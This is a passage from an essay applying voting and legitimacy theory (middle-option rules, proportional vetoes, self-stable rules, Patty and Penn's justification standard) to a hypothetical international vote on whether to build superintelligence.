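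A lottery seems a particularly bad way to decide whether to build, because later draws can't make up for an unlucky one if its result is permanent. If the world repeated the same lottery every ten years until "build" came up, the chance of building within five draws would be about 81%. The lottery also stops being stable once the result is drawn, since a majority would then prefer a known alternative and could demand another draw. Removing "build" from the lottery doesn't help, because "never" would then win outright.

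The case for choosing at random is strongest when two options tie exactly, because any fixed method of choosing would favour one side. Even then, governments might prefer to wait and vote again.

### A middle option and a list of acceptable ones

When Swiss voters choose between a constitutional initiative, a counter-proposal and the status quo, majority preferences can form a cycle. The current rule then adopts whichever proposal beats the status quo. In *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024) argue that this invites strategic voting, and cite a 2010 initiative on deporting foreign criminals. They propose adopting the middle option instead, which is normally the counter-proposal.

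In Bern, the rule proposed by Gersbach and colleagues would have chosen the compromise on pay. Voters who ranked the compromise last to create a cycle would have made the compromise win. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if everyone votes sincerely under their rule, no group can gain by jointly changing its votes. If groups instead settle on strategic votes that none can improve on, the outcome is the same.

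In a vote on build, conditional and never, the middle option would be conditional. But the proposal can't guarantee sincere voting in an electorate like the three-bloc example. If the build bloc voted for never over build, never would beat both rivals, and the bloc would get its second choice instead of conditional, its third. The proposal works best when few voters rank the middle option last, so it would suit a superintelligence vote only if most build supporters preferred conditional to never.

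The other proposal, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), studies which options a society should consent to and leaves the final choice for later. Each voter rates the options and marks which are acceptable. Society can reject an option because too few people accept it, because it harms a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better option is available.

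Their basic rule for protecting minorities gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. Let s be a group's share of the electorate. It can block an option if all its members find that option unacceptable and all of them prefer more than 1 − s of the options to it. Suppose each bloc in the example accepts its top two:

| Option | Bloc that ranks it last | Share of options the bloc prefers to it | Share needed to block it | Result |
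|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Never (34%) | 75% | More than 66% | Blocked |
| Never | Conditional (36%) | 75% | More than 64% | Blocked |
| Delay | Build (30%) | 75% | More than 70% | Blocked |
| Conditional | None | – | – | Accepted |

Each bloc can veto its last choice, which leaves only conditional permission. The build bloc also finds this option unacceptable but can't block it, because the bloc prefers only half of the options to it. The 64% who prefer a permanent ban to conditional permission can't block it together either, because the ban is only one of the four options.

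A variant that Dong and colleagues prefer compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the option. It protects small groups slightly better than the basic rule and never approves an option that most voters find unacceptable. Conditional also passes this test, with 70% acceptance. But if the never bloc accepted only a ban and the build bloc still rejected conditional, only 36% would accept conditional, and the rule would approve nothing, so the default would continue.

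Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including political surveys, ratings of AI answers to ethical questions and preferences about who should receive a kidney. In all nine political surveys and all 60 kidney cases, the basic veto rule approved options that most voters rejected. In 37 of the kidney cases, a simple 50% threshold approved options that a minority could have vetoed. The preferred variant avoided both problems in all five datasets.

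This is a promising way to narrow a long list of treaties, but the results depend on who writes the list. If drafters offered two versions of a permanent ban, the conditional bloc could use its basic veto only on the worse one. It would prefer only three of the five options, or 60%, to the other version, which is too few for a veto. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are truthful, but a bloc could gain by calling acceptable options unacceptable.

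### Voting on the rule itself

Letting voters choose the voting rule can recreate the cycle if everyone can foresee the results. Ranked pairs would choose conditional and instant runoff would choose never, so instant runoff wins 64–36. A rule that would choose build could then beat instant runoff 66–34.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study groups that choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. They call a rule self-stable if no other rule could replace it in a vote held under the rule itself, and find that such a rule doesn't always exist. In the invented electorate, requiring a two-thirds majority to change the rule would stop both of these replacements, so the group would keep whichever rule the founders had adopted first, ranked pairs or instant runoff.

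Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, suggests asking people which procedure they think is right and choosing the option that the largest number of those procedures would produce. If voters were equally divided among the seven rules in the first table, five sevenths of them would back a rule that chooses conditional. This works only if people judge procedures on their merits. If they favoured whichever rule gave them a better result, the build and never blocs would both choose instant runoff over ranked pairs.

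### Justifying a choice that isn't the best

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, the political scientists Patty and Penn accept that there is often no best option and ask why anyone should respect the decision anyway. They argue that a government has to justify its choice by giving a principle for comparing options, such as majority preference, and explaining how the principle led it to choose this option over the alternatives.

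In *The Possible Dream*, a review of the book, Nou explains that each step of the decision must fit the principle and that later steps must follow from earlier ones. If the principle is majority preference, a group could justify conditional permission by starting with "build", then moving to "delay", which beats "build", and then to "conditional", which beats both. The group leaves out "never" because it loses to "build", which the group has already considered.

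Similar arguments work for never and build. Never beats conditional and delay, and build drops out because it loses to both. Build beats never, and conditional and delay drop out because they lose to never. No such argument works for delay. Only never beats conditional, so the group could leave out conditional only by pointing to never, which also beats delay. Patty and Penn (2014) write that one can always find an explanation, "though not for every possible choice".

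Requiring decision-makers to give reasons could improve a real decision. Patty and Penn favour rules that limit a bill to a single subject, because they make it easier to connect a decision to the principle behind it. By that standard, a legislature should decide separately on a permanent ban, a pause on other AI and a new regulator, or at least justify each one. If reasons were required, a conference that chose conditional permission would also have to explain to the 64% who prefer a ban why their majority didn't decide the outcome.

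The strongest objection is that this standard permits three incompatible decisions about superintelligence. A chair who wanted to build could begin with "never", a chair who wanted a permanent ban could begin with "delay", and both could give valid justifications. The chair could therefore still control the agenda by choosing which argument to make. Patty and Penn could reply that they did not promise a unique answer, and that ruling out delay is still progress.

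Nou points out that Patty and Penn's theory takes the guiding principle as given. Patty and Penn agree, writing in a later chapter, *Theory and Method*, that their theory offers no guidance about how the principle "should" be configured. Yet people may disagree most about the principle. One government could appeal to majority preference, another to avoiding extinction and a third to saving people who are dying now.

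Patty and Penn open their book with such a case. In 2004, the US Supreme Court considered whether Pennsylvania had drawn its electoral districts unfairly. All the justices agreed that severe manipulation of districts was incompatible with democracy, but they couldn't agree on a standard for judging it. Four of the nine concluded that courts couldn't decide such claims. An international body that agreed superintelligence was dangerous but couldn't agree on a principle might also decline to decide, in which case building would continue.

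Patty and Penn use "legitimacy" to mean that people should accept a decision, which doesn't imply that they will. A government with advanced laboratories could understand the reasons for a ban, find them consistent and still refuse to comply.
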